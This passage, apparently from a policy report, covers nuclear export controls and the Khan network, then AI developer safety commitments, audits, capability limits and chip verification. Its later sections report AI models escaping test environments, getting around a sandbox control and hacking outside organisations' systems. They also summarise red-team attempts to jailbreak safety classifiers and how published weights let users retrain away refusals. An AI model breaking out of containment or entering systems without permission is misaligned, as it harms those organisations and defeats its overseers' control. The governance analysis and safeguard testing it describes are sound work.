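He also knew who made the parts. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Pakistan had begun buying from Urenco's suppliers that August, when a physicist at its embassy in Belgium asked a Dutch firm for inverters, devices that control the speed of centrifuge motors. Purchases grew quickly over the next few years. Many of the suppliers could sell legally. German licensing law, for example, covered only goods on the export control list, so a customer who knew the list could order a part before the final machining that would make it a listed item.

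Penalties for suppliers who broke the law depended heavily on when they did it. Albrecht Migule exported entire plants for making uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. German authorities pursued him only after heavy American pressure, and he received a suspended sentence of eight months. In 1998 another German manager, Ernst Piffl, got three and a half years for exporting thousands of unfinished parts for the small tubes that draw gas out of a centrifuge, according to exportcontrols.info's *Team GmbH and Ernest Piffl*. In 2005 a court sentenced the head of a third firm to seven years and three months. Ricke points out that German investigators had found this last case without a tip from a foreign intelligence service.

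#### From buyer to seller

By the late 1980s Khan's purchasing network had also begun to sell. Iran received centrifuge assistance in 1987, and North Korea and Libya followed. Libya ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges. Each has about a hundred different components, so Albright and Hinderstein calculate in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* that the order came to around a million parts.

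The network divided the work among about half a dozen main workshops in Africa, Asia and the Middle East, which imported metal, machine tools and smaller parts, often from Europe. The workshops sent their finished parts to Dubai under false end-user certificates, and the network repackaged them there for Libya. Each firm could see its own drawings and customer, but not the plant the parts were for.

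Some suppliers knew what their products were for. Johan Meyer, whose South African company Tradefin made equipment for feeding gas into the centrifuges, admitted to prosecutors that he knew it was for an enrichment plant. By contrast, the owners of Scomi Precision Engineering, whose Malaysian factory made aluminium parts, seemed unaware of what the network was doing. Albright and Hinderstein think many suppliers were somewhere in between. They did not know what the parts were for, and felt little pressure from conscience or fear of punishment to check the story they had been told.

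Governments had less excuse. American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan, because they wanted to keep watching him. The Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* reports that intelligence agencies kept objecting to shutting down his operation, and that policymakers often put other goals first. Robert Einhorn, a senior American nonproliferation official, told the newspaper that officials could have stopped the network as they knew it "at any time". Other officials said the intelligence was too limited to act on, even in 2000 and 2001.

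In October 2003 the United States and its allies seized Malaysian centrifuge parts from the BBC China, a ship bound for Libya. They missed the Turkish parts aboard, which Libya later handed over. Khan confessed on his arrest in February 2004, and Pakistan pardoned him and placed him under house arrest. Courts elsewhere imposed sentences ranging from fines to seven years in prison, according to Norway's defence research institute, FFI (2007).

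The network had exploited two gaps. Malaysia belonged to none of the main supplier groups and had weak export laws. South Africa and Turkey belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so firms there could buy from other members with almost no checks on what they would do with the goods.

### Four clubs of governments

Export controls work badly if a buyer can get the same goods from another country, so supplier governments coordinate their lists of controlled goods, mainly through four groups.

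| Group | Began | What it covers | Why governments set it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zangger Committee | 1971 | Nuclear material and specially designed equipment | To agree on what the NPT's export rule meant |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | The same, plus dual-use goods since 1992 | India's nuclear test of 1974 |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemicals, microbes, toxins and related equipment | Iraq's chemical attacks on Iran |
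| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods, including electronics | To replace the West's Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc |

Members of these groups agree on common lists, but the groups are not treaty organisations, and each government writes its own law and decides which exports to license. A member can also impose stricter controls on its own, as the United States did in 2022 for advanced AI chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention separately sets binding limits on chemical trade with countries outside the treaty.

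The Australia Group shows how informal such a club can be. By 1990 its members controlled a core list of nine chemicals and circulated a longer warning list to their industries. According to an archive's summary of a British record, *Pages 14-15 from FCO 8-6807*, Japan resisted adding to the warning list at a meeting in Paris, probably in 1987, and the others politely but firmly rejected an American attempt to give the group a political existence.

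After the Khan scandal, the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed in May 2004 that every member should adopt a catch-all rule. At least in countries that enforced it, the rule closed the gap that had let buyers avoid controls by ordering parts just below the listed specification.

Preventing cases like Malaysia's required a rule that also applied to countries outside the export-control clubs. In April 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to make it a crime to help terrorists and other non-state groups get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to maintain effective export controls. Albright and Hinderstein expected problems because some developing countries thought such duties should come from a negotiated treaty, and because many governments would need help to write the laws, let alone enforce them.

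### Where companies come in

Companies are not members of any of the four groups, but governments need their technical advice. An official may not know which grade of pump an ordinary factory uses or who else sells it. When the United States restricted exports of five chemicals to Iran and Iraq in March 1984, it asked its chemical industry whether the two countries could buy them elsewhere. A control list written without such advice could easily stop harmless trade or omit a product that a weapons programme needs.

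Firms can also tip off the authorities. The Australia Group's members asked chemical companies to report foreign enquiries about the chemicals on the warning list, and according to the British record, larger manufacturers were willing to cooperate. A report is useful even if the firm refuses the order, because the authorities learn what someone is trying to buy.

Companies get much less information back. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group tell each other about licences they have refused, but companies are not part of this exchange. If France refuses a licence for a sale, a German firm later approached by the same buyer learns of the refusal only if the German government tells it. In 2005 even the IAEA did not routinely receive these notices. Governments keep them secret to protect their sources and the reputations of innocent buyers, among other reasons. But this means that exporters,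 who have to decide first whether to pursue a sale, can lack important information about the customer.

Resolution 1540 binds governments rather than companies, but it calls on governments to inform companies of their duties and work with them. Germany has hosted meetings for this purpose in Wiesbaden. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that studies how industry might regulate itself, reports that its staff attended the November 2015 meeting.

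#### Leybold's change of policy

Companies do most of their export-control work through a compliance programme. Its staff must classify products and check customers, and ideally they can stop an order that the sales department wants.

Leybold, a German maker of vacuum pumps and furnaces, had good reason to set up an export control office. Under its earlier name, Leybold Heraeus, it and its sister companies had been major suppliers to secret nuclear weapons programmes in Iraq, Iran, South Africa and Pakistan. It set up the office in May 1991, and in March 1992 its board announced a charter committing the firm to nonproliferation. The resulting policies went further than the new German law required. ISIS's *Building a Corporate Nonproliferation Ethic* presented the company as an example for others.

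The company probably did not act from conscience alone, since a series of scandals had just embarrassed German exporters and their executives were now personally accountable. FAS's *Self Regulation* lists several selfish reasons for a firm to do more than the law requires, including protecting its reputation, the chance to avoid stricter rules and possibly faster customs clearance. These reasons apply most strongly to a large company with a reputation to protect, because a small trader hoping for one very profitable sale has much less to lose.

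A compliance programme also can't take back the knowledge that former employees have. In 2004 Swiss police arrested a man on suspicion of trying to obtain centrifuge parts for Libya. He had worked for Leybold Heraeus in the 1970s and early 1980s, long before the company changed its export practices.

### The reactor exporters' code

Companies that export whole nuclear power plants tried writing their own rules. In October 2008 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, brought the main reactor vendors together with outside experts. Private foundations and Carnegie paid for the talks, and neither governments nor the IAEA supervised them, according to World Nuclear News' *Reactor vendors sign up to code*. Lawyers attended to make sure competitors did not exchange commercial secrets.

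Nine nuclear power companies from Canada, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States adopted the principles of conduct on 15 September 2011. Carnegie Endowment's *World's leading nuclear power companies adopt principles of conduct* (2011) lists ten names, one of them a joint venture between two of the others. No Chinese company adopted the principles, although China was building reactors in Pakistan at the time.

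The code has six principles, which cover safety, physical security, the environment and spent fuel, compensation for accidents, nonproliferation, and ethics. Several require a vendor to assess the customer's country before signing a contract. The vendor should ask, for example, whether the country has a working safety regulator or is building one, and whether accident victims could get compensation.

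Under the nonproliferation principle, vendors promise to consider the needs of IAEA inspectors in their designs and to pay special attention to the peaceful use of sensitive items they deliver. They also promise to tell their own government, and other vendors where appropriate, about serious proliferation concerns over what they have supplied. This is the most useful promise in the code, because a vendor's engineers may spend years at a customer's site and notice things that officials would not see. If a country becomes a concern, vendors promise to follow their own government's instructions. The *Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters' Principles of Conduct* (2015) gives leaving the NPT and testing a nuclear bomb as examples of such a concern, though a government would be unlikely to need a vendor to report either.

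The nuclear plant manufacturers' Principles of Conduct state that they "create no legal duty", and they set no penalty for a company that ignores them. According to JAIF's *About NuPoC*, each vendor decides how to apply the code internally, and the companies were to meet from time to time to review progress. The only real sanction was embarrassment in front of competitors. The companies also had a commercial motive. Eco-Business' *Nuclear plant manufacturers developed Principles of Conduct* reports that sources at the manufacturers called the declaration "beneficial to sales" because it would reassure customers.

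The companies revised the code repeatedly, and the latest version took effect in January 2015. Areva's purchasing department recommended it to suppliers in *Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct* (AREVA, 2013). Carnegie suspended the project in 2016, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct*. In October 2020 the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF), a trade body, still described Toshiba, Hitachi-GE and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries as committed to the six principles. The code therefore seems to survive as a promise by individual companies, without the meetings where they were supposed to answer to one another.

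### Lost sales and delayed weapons

Exporters have complained for decades that controls hand business to foreign rivals. Pfaudler's experience supports the complaint, since Iraq found an Italian supplier instead. The complaint still has influence in Germany. In 2012 the economics ministry wanted to remove special German rules that it said put exporters at a disadvantage within Europe, and Ricke wrote his study partly to argue against this. But in January 2026 the German parliament made the law stricter, voting to treat many breaches of foreign trade law as crimes rather than administrative offences to implement an EU directive on sanctions, according to PwC Deutschland's *Germany* (2026).

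The complaint is much weaker when the rivals' governments cooperate. In a case reported in early 1990, the Dutch subsidiary of a British firm planned to build a pesticide plant in Iran that would have handled a key ingredient of the nerve agent VX. The United States lobbied within the Australia Group, and the Dutch government blocked the sale. Iran then approached Swiss and Italian firms, but they too pulled out under American pressure, so no competitor won the contract that the Dutch firm had lost. European diplomats believed that construction had stopped.

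The government wants companies to forgo sales to weapons programmes. Companies deserve more sympathy when a legitimate customer tires of waiting for a licence and buys elsewhere. These losses are hard to measure because such customers rarely say why they left. They do not seem to have ruined German industry, since Germany was the world's largest exporter of goods from 2003 to 2008, well after it had tightened its controls. Makers of pumps or machine tools could still have suffered real losses that don't show up in the national total.

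There is reasonably good evidence that export controls delay weapons programmes, but less evidence that they prevent them. According to the British record of the Paris meeting, controls had raised costs and slowed programmes but had not stopped Iraq's chemical capability from growing. Libya's corroded equipment at Rabta fits the same pattern. In the Khan case, Tradefin tried and failed to make the steel rotors for Libya's centrifuges, which cannot work without them. Libya would not have had this problem if it could have ordered rotors openly from an experienced manufacturer.

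Delaying a programme helps only if somebody uses the time, and ISIS warns that export controls may not slow a programme for long enough for other tools, such as IAEA inspections, to work. Iran and Libya both came close to having large enrichment plants before the world found out. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, more than twenty years after its first orders to Urenco's suppliers. The difficulty of the technology surely caused some of that delay, and nobody can say how much was due to the controls, which were weak for most of that period.

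Controls are also less effective once a buyer has learned to make the goods. By 2005 Albright and Hinderstein were most worried about the network's centrifuge designs and manufacturing manuals, which anyone could copy and hide. A customs officer can open a crate of aluminium tubes but has little chance of finding a drawing sent as a file.

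## What AI developers have promised and who may check it

A trained AI model is a file too, but its developer can keep the file in a data centre and sell customers the ability to send it questions and get answers. No arms control treaty covers these models. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Since 2024 they have made promises to governments, and the European Union and California have given those promises some legal force.

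| Commitment | Who signed or is covered | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Nobody in particular | None stated |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | About two dozen companies at first, without Meta | The EU's AI Office, plus outside evaluators for most new frontier models | Under the law behind the code, up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
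| California's frontier AI law, in force January 2026 | Every large developer, by law | State officials, mainly from the companies' own reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six American companies | An auditor hired by the company | None stated |

### Seoul, Brussels and Sacramento

Companies made the Seoul promises on 21 May 2024, at an AI summit held by Britain and South Korea. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

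The promise is strong on paper, but each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025, so at least eight of the 20 had missed the deadline.

The Seoul commitments treat trade secrets much as managed access does. A company may keep sensitive commercial details from the public, but it should share them with trusted parties such as its home government. No one is responsible for making sure it does. In March 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model and published the safety information only weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google said it was keeping them, and no official had the authority to decide who was right.

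The European Union started with a law instead. Its AI Act of 2024 puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra ones for models capable enough to pose a "systemic risk". In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that gives companies one way to meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, complaining that the code went further than the Act. It still has to comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

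A company that signed the safety chapter has to assess four risks from its most capable models: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Before releasing each model, it must send a report on it to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator. It also has to bring in independent evaluators, unless it has already shown a similar model to be safe or has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine companies, up to a maximum of €600 million for one with a turnover of €20 billion.

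California's law applies most heavily to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, report on each new frontier model it releases, and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It must also disclose how far it used outside evaluators, but it does not have to hire an auditor. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required annual independent audits.

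Under the California law, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, which turns the kind of promise that companies made in Seoul into a legal duty. The developer can change the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. It can also black out trade secrets, as long as it explains why and keeps the full text for five years. But a fine of $1 million is only 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for even the smallest company in this class.

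### The White House accord

Newsom signed the Californian law on 29 September 2025. Exactly a year later, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety.

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the accord, as did the president of OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed in Seoul, did not sign it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists some of the industry's safety incidents from the months before the accord. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got onto the internet during tests and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and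 Meta had disclosed similar failures.

The document fills a single page, apart from the signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of its text, which commits each company to four things:

- The company will monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. This covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and the company must make sure its models do not hack into systems.
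- An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board will receive reports from the people who run the controls, the internal team and the outside auditor.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and accepted that turning the commitments into law might eventually make sense. Trump told reporters that until then the accord is "morally binding" and AI companies should police themselves.

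Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies already followed several of the accord's practices. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as "deliberately light-touch". Basu reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

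The government then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In October it told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). However, the accord gives the task force no penalty to impose.

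The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force and the six companies agreed on those reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The audit itself has no deadline, so a company could meet every deadline without ever receiving an audit report.

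The auditors are also supposed to start a month before the standards they might audit against have to exist, which is a little odd. Those standards are internal to each company, so the same behaviour could pass at one and fail at another. Suppose one company requires staff to test every week that a model cannot reach the internet, and another requires the test once before release. An auditor could truthfully report that both companies meet their standards, but a reader would learn little about which one was safer.

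### Who audits an AI company

Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays for the audit. By contrast, the international inspectorates for chemical and nuclear plants choose which inspectors to send, and governments can only reject individual inspectors. The accord also has only six signatories, so an auditor that works for three of them could lose a third of its business by offending one.

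Companies also pay their financial auditors, and financial audits are still useful. But American law specifies what those auditors must examine, and a public board inspects audit firms and can bar them from auditing listed companies. Under the accord, nobody specifies what auditors must examine, and nobody inspects the auditors or can bar them.

The accord also does not specify what the auditor may see. An auditor checking the control that keeps a model off the internet during tests could confirm from the company's written policy that the control exists, and from its computer settings that it is switched on. To find out whether it works, the auditor would have to try to get past it or read the records of earlier tests. OpenAI had such a control, but Deutscher recounts that the model behind a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, got around it. An auditor who had seen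 only the policy and the settings would probably have approved the control.

The results go to the board committee, and the accord does not require the company to publish them or send them to the government. Reporting to the board is still better than reporting to the chief executive, who may not want to hear bad news. On the day of the signing, Basu notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee could have asked about those warnings if someone had told it about them. How much the committee can do depends on the company. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so he can replace directors who oppose him.

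Qualified auditors may be hard to find. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* listed several things that plans for a federal AI law took for granted but that did not yet exist, including methods for evaluating models, measures of loss of control, and certified assessors. The institute expected all this to take years to build, and warned that Congress might cancel state laws such as California's before these were ready, leaving a gap. A start-up called AIUC has published a framework for AI safety audits, with advice from several AI companies and more than 250 executives of large corporations. Their involvement may help the framework get used, but most of the advisers work for companies that make or buy AI products.

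The government could also check developers itself. An executive order of June 2026 told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a scheme in which developers give officials access to models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, criticises the scheme as secretive. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* argues that a review like this may help officials understand the risks of AI, but that managing them takes independent self-regulation, with outsiders who can check whether companies keep their commitments. BBB National Programs runs self-regulation schemes for other industries, so it is recommending the kind of work it does, but the distinction is useful. Officials who test a model for 30 days learn about that model, but much less about how the company behaves for the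 rest of the year, including how it uses more capable unreleased models.

#### Evaluators with a badge

In September 2026 Amodei made the more demanding proposal that frontier developers give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called it a "great idea" and said his company would do the same.

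The Soviet inspectors at the Hercules missile plant in Utah also had a permanent post at a private company, but they had to stay outside the gates. An AI evaluator could not work from outside, because a dangerous model leaves over a network and looks like any other data. An evaluator inside could follow a safety test from start to finish, or ask an engineer at lunch why the team had skipped one. Companies would also find it harder to hide problems from someone who is there every day than from an auditor who visits once a year.

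However, resident evaluators will see trade secrets. An AI company's most valuable secrets are its training methods and the model itself, and both can be copied. The drug companies had the same worry about their bacterial strains. Managed access could help AI companies too. For instance, an evaluator might test a model through a company computer without being able to copy it, and read the results of a training run without seeing the code.

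As a voluntary scheme, however, resident evaluation has the same weakness as the accord's audits. If the company picks the evaluators and can remove them, they have a reason to soften their criticism. They would be much more independent if the company could not remove them on its own, and if they could report serious problems to a regulator or the public without its permission.

### What the companies' leaders want

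By late 2026 the heads of several AI companies were asking for more than promises, but their proposals differed. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body. It would provide the agreed tests that are now missing, so that auditors could hold different companies to the same standard. The body would need technical experts, most of whom work for the companies, and the hard part is using their knowledge without letting them decide what counts as a pass.

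In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called for a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The law would also let the government block risky training. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, so that people had time to study the stronger model first. Amodei opposes a general pause.

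On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on capability instead. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. They would raise the limit in stages, moving to each stage only after showing that their safeguards were good enough for it. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

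A limit needs something to measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (In practice it works with pieces of words.) If the words that actually came next had probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

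Suppose a model gave the three words of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse of that, 4, the same as for a model that gave four possible words equal probability at each step. A better model has a lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum.

Perplexity is attractive for this purpose because it is a single number, takes little computation, and has fallen steadily as models have become more capable. An outsider could check it by running the model on a text the company had never seen.

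Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks, which can make it much better at programming, for example, without making it better at predicting text. A company that had reached the floor could therefore put all its computing power into reinforcement learning and make its model more capable with no apparent change in perplexity.

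Perplexity also seems unlikely to show how far AI exceeds human ability. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues tested people on predicting the next token, the task that perplexity measures, and found that even fairly small models of the time beat them. Those models could do very little of what people can do. The companies would have to choose the perplexity limit on other grounds, probably by looking at what models with a given perplexity had been able to do. Kaplan's objections are strong enough that perplexity should not be the only measure, but a limit could combine it with tests of dangerous abilities and a cap on the computing power used for reinforcement learning.

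Each of the three plans depends on competitors cooperating, which raises a question of competition law, because a joint promise to slow down might look like a cartel. The companies that wrote the reactor exporters' code had lawyers present for this reason. Altman has said OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety. That is true of what a company does alone, but less obviously true of an agreed limit on every company's products.

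### Captured rules and empty promises

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). On this view, the leading companies want expensive rules because they can afford them and new competitors cannot. Critics have made the same argument about big chemical companies and big DNA suppliers.

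The cost argument is right that compliance is a heavier burden for smaller companies. If evaluators, tests and lawyers cost $20 million a year, that is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion and 4 percent for one with $500 million. But a law can exempt small companies, as California's mostly does. The companies still covered would all be very large, and $20 million would not be a serious obstacle for any of them.

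The proposed waiting period is a better test of the charge, because it would make the leaders lose time, which they value more. Suppose company A is four months ahead of company B, and the law makes A wait 75 days, or about two and a half months. If the law does not cover B, A's lead shrinks to a month and a half. If B must also wait when it reaches the same point, A's lead returns to four months. A company that only wanted to protect its position would have chosen a different rule, because this one would at best preserve its lead and would hurt it badly if some rival, perhaps in another country, could ignore the rule.

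Government power to block training is more open to abuse. Officials would have to judge whether a training run was risky, and they would probably rely on experts from the established companies. An approach that none of those companies used might look risky simply because it was unfamiliar. This risk of capture is a good reason to choose the regulator's advisers carefully and to let companies appeal. It is a weaker reason to have no regulator, especially as the accord also gives the industry control over its rules by letting the same six companies write their own standards and choose their own auditors.

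Critics of voluntary promises have the opposite complaint, that companies can easily make them and then break them without penalty. The record supports these critics. Companies missed the Seoul deadline without consequences. The accord has no penalties, and competition gives each signatory a reason to cut corners. ABC News mentions competition with China, the profit motive and resistance from Trump himself as obstacles to slowing down. It also quotes Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, who suggested judging AI companies as people judge airlines, by whether they arrive safely. But airlines owe their safety record partly to regulators, who can ground their planes.

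The best reply is that voluntary promises can become binding. After companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, California was able to require large developers to have one and follow it. Similarly, the US government built on screening that DNA suppliers had begun voluntarily. Employees, journalists and investors can also hold a company to a published promise, and American law already forbids companies to deceive their customers. A company that falsely claimed to have had an audit could therefore be breaking the law, even though no law required the audit.

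This reply works best for promises that are specific and public. Anyone will be able to see whether a company that promised to hire an auditor by 31 December has announced one, but it will be much harder to tell whether the auditor saw anything important. Promises can also delay a law, because a government that has just obtained a voluntary accord can say it has dealt with the problem. Sacks's reaction suggests this is a real possibility.

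### The companies' own rules on weapons

AI developers act as gatekeepers, like the firms that screen DNA orders. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all forbid customers to use their models to make chemical or biological weapons. They train the models to refuse such requests, and some also use classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor conversations and stop those that become dangerous. Staff can close the accounts of people who keep trying.

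In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI took similar precautions for biology with ChatGPT agent that July. Neither company had proof that its model was that dangerous. Both followed their own frameworks, which is some evidence that the frameworks matter.

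*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of its classifiers. Researchers asked 183 people to find one trick that would make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions. The testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded, but that early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version blocked more than 95 percent of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14 percent without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 3,800 more refusals per million harmless conversations. In a public trial in February 2025, four people got through all eight levels, one of them with a single general trick.

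These protections work only while the company runs the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and run the model. A user can then leave out the classifier and retrain the model until it stops refusing. The developer of such a model has to remove dangerous knowledge before release or not publish the weights.

No weapons treaty requires any of this, and no treaty body wrote the developers' rules or checks them. An AI developer has no chemicals to declare under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the treaty's inspectors have no reason to visit its data centre. If a company dropped its rule against nerve agent questions, it would not have to tell the OPCW.

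The separation is less complete in law. The Chemical Weapons Convention also forbids helping anyone, in any way, to do what it bans. In many countries, the laws that put it into effect would make it a crime for a developer to knowingly help a customer make sarin. The case is harder if the developer helped unknowingly, by answering a stranger's series of innocent-looking questions. The Biological Weapons Convention requires governments to "prevent" the development of biological weapons as well as to prohibit it. A government could reasonably treat a duty to screen AI users as part of this obligation, just as it could a duty to screen DNA orders.

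AI rules now provide some outside checking instead. The EU code lists these weapons among the risks that companies have to assess, and California treats help with making them as a possible catastrophic risk. Auditors under the White House accord should look at controls on biological and chemical threats too. They may struggle to find people who know enough about both nerve agents and classifiers, and the most informative tests would involve information that a company should not circulate. The OPCW and its scientific advisers know well which chemical questions are dangerous, and could help design such tests without carrying out inspections.

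### What Chinese developers have signed

The Chinese company Zhipu AI was one of the original 16 signatories of the Seoul commitments, and two others, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined later. None of the 12 companies that METR counted as having a framework in March 2025 was Chinese, so all three appear to have missed the deadline for one. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories to the EU code, although the AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe. All six signatories of the White House accord are American.

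In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, signed separate safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect their data and be open about what their models can do. These commitments resemble the Western ones but leave out the Seoul promise to stop if a risk crosses a threshold. They also include no foreign checks on compliance and no stated penalty for breaking them.

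Chinese developers do answer to their own government. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator if their service could influence public opinion. That gives the regulator more direct power over a product's release than Trump's accord gives any American official. But the assessments have focused on political content, and foreigners have no right to see the results.

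American companies give this as a reason not to slow down alone. Amodei thinks the United States and China could most easily agree to ban "certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI", such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

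## Chip makers and the verification of an AI agreement

An agreement between governments to limit AI would need something outsiders can check. A model is hard to check because it is a file, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which someone has to make, ship, house and power.

Very few companies can make these chips, because each chip has billions of tiny transistors and requires some of the world's most sophisticated factories (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them for Nvidia and many of its rivals, and one Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the finest patterns. A government could learn a lot from these three firms about where new chips go.

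Chips are also easier to count than nuclear material. A plutonium plant's accounts never balance exactly, but an inspector can count exactly how many chips are in a building that should hold 10,000. Large numbers of chips are hard to hide because they use so much power. With cooling and other equipment, a modern AI chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 10,000 of them need about 14 megawatts, as much as a small town.

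In other ways, chips and models are much harder to control than plutonium. Someone can copy a model without removing the original, so the theft doesn't show up in an inventory as missing plutonium would. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a pocket-sized drive, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. AI developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb is fairly stable. If better methods halved the computing needed each year, a job that takes 40,000 chips today would take 10,000 in two years.

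Chips also have many ordinary uses. Nvidia's were originally made for video games, and the same chip can be used to recommend videos or train a dangerous model without any physical change. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts this with the INF Treaty, under which inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by measuring neutrons. The paper argues that no comparable measurement can reveal a harmful AI capability in advance. Counting chips can therefore help limit how much computing a country does, but inspectors would need other evidence to know what the computing was for.

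### American export rules in late 2026

The United States began requiring licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and H800, slightly weaker chips that fell just below the licensing threshold, and sold them to Chinese customers until officials tightened the rules a year later. Khan's buyers had also taken advantage of the exact wording of control lists, though Nvidia did so openly and legally.

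The Biden administration's last attempt, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have created a worldwide licensing system and controlled exports of some model weights. Nvidia, other companies and some allied governments publicly opposed it. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally repealed most of the rule, including the export classification for model weights, only in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

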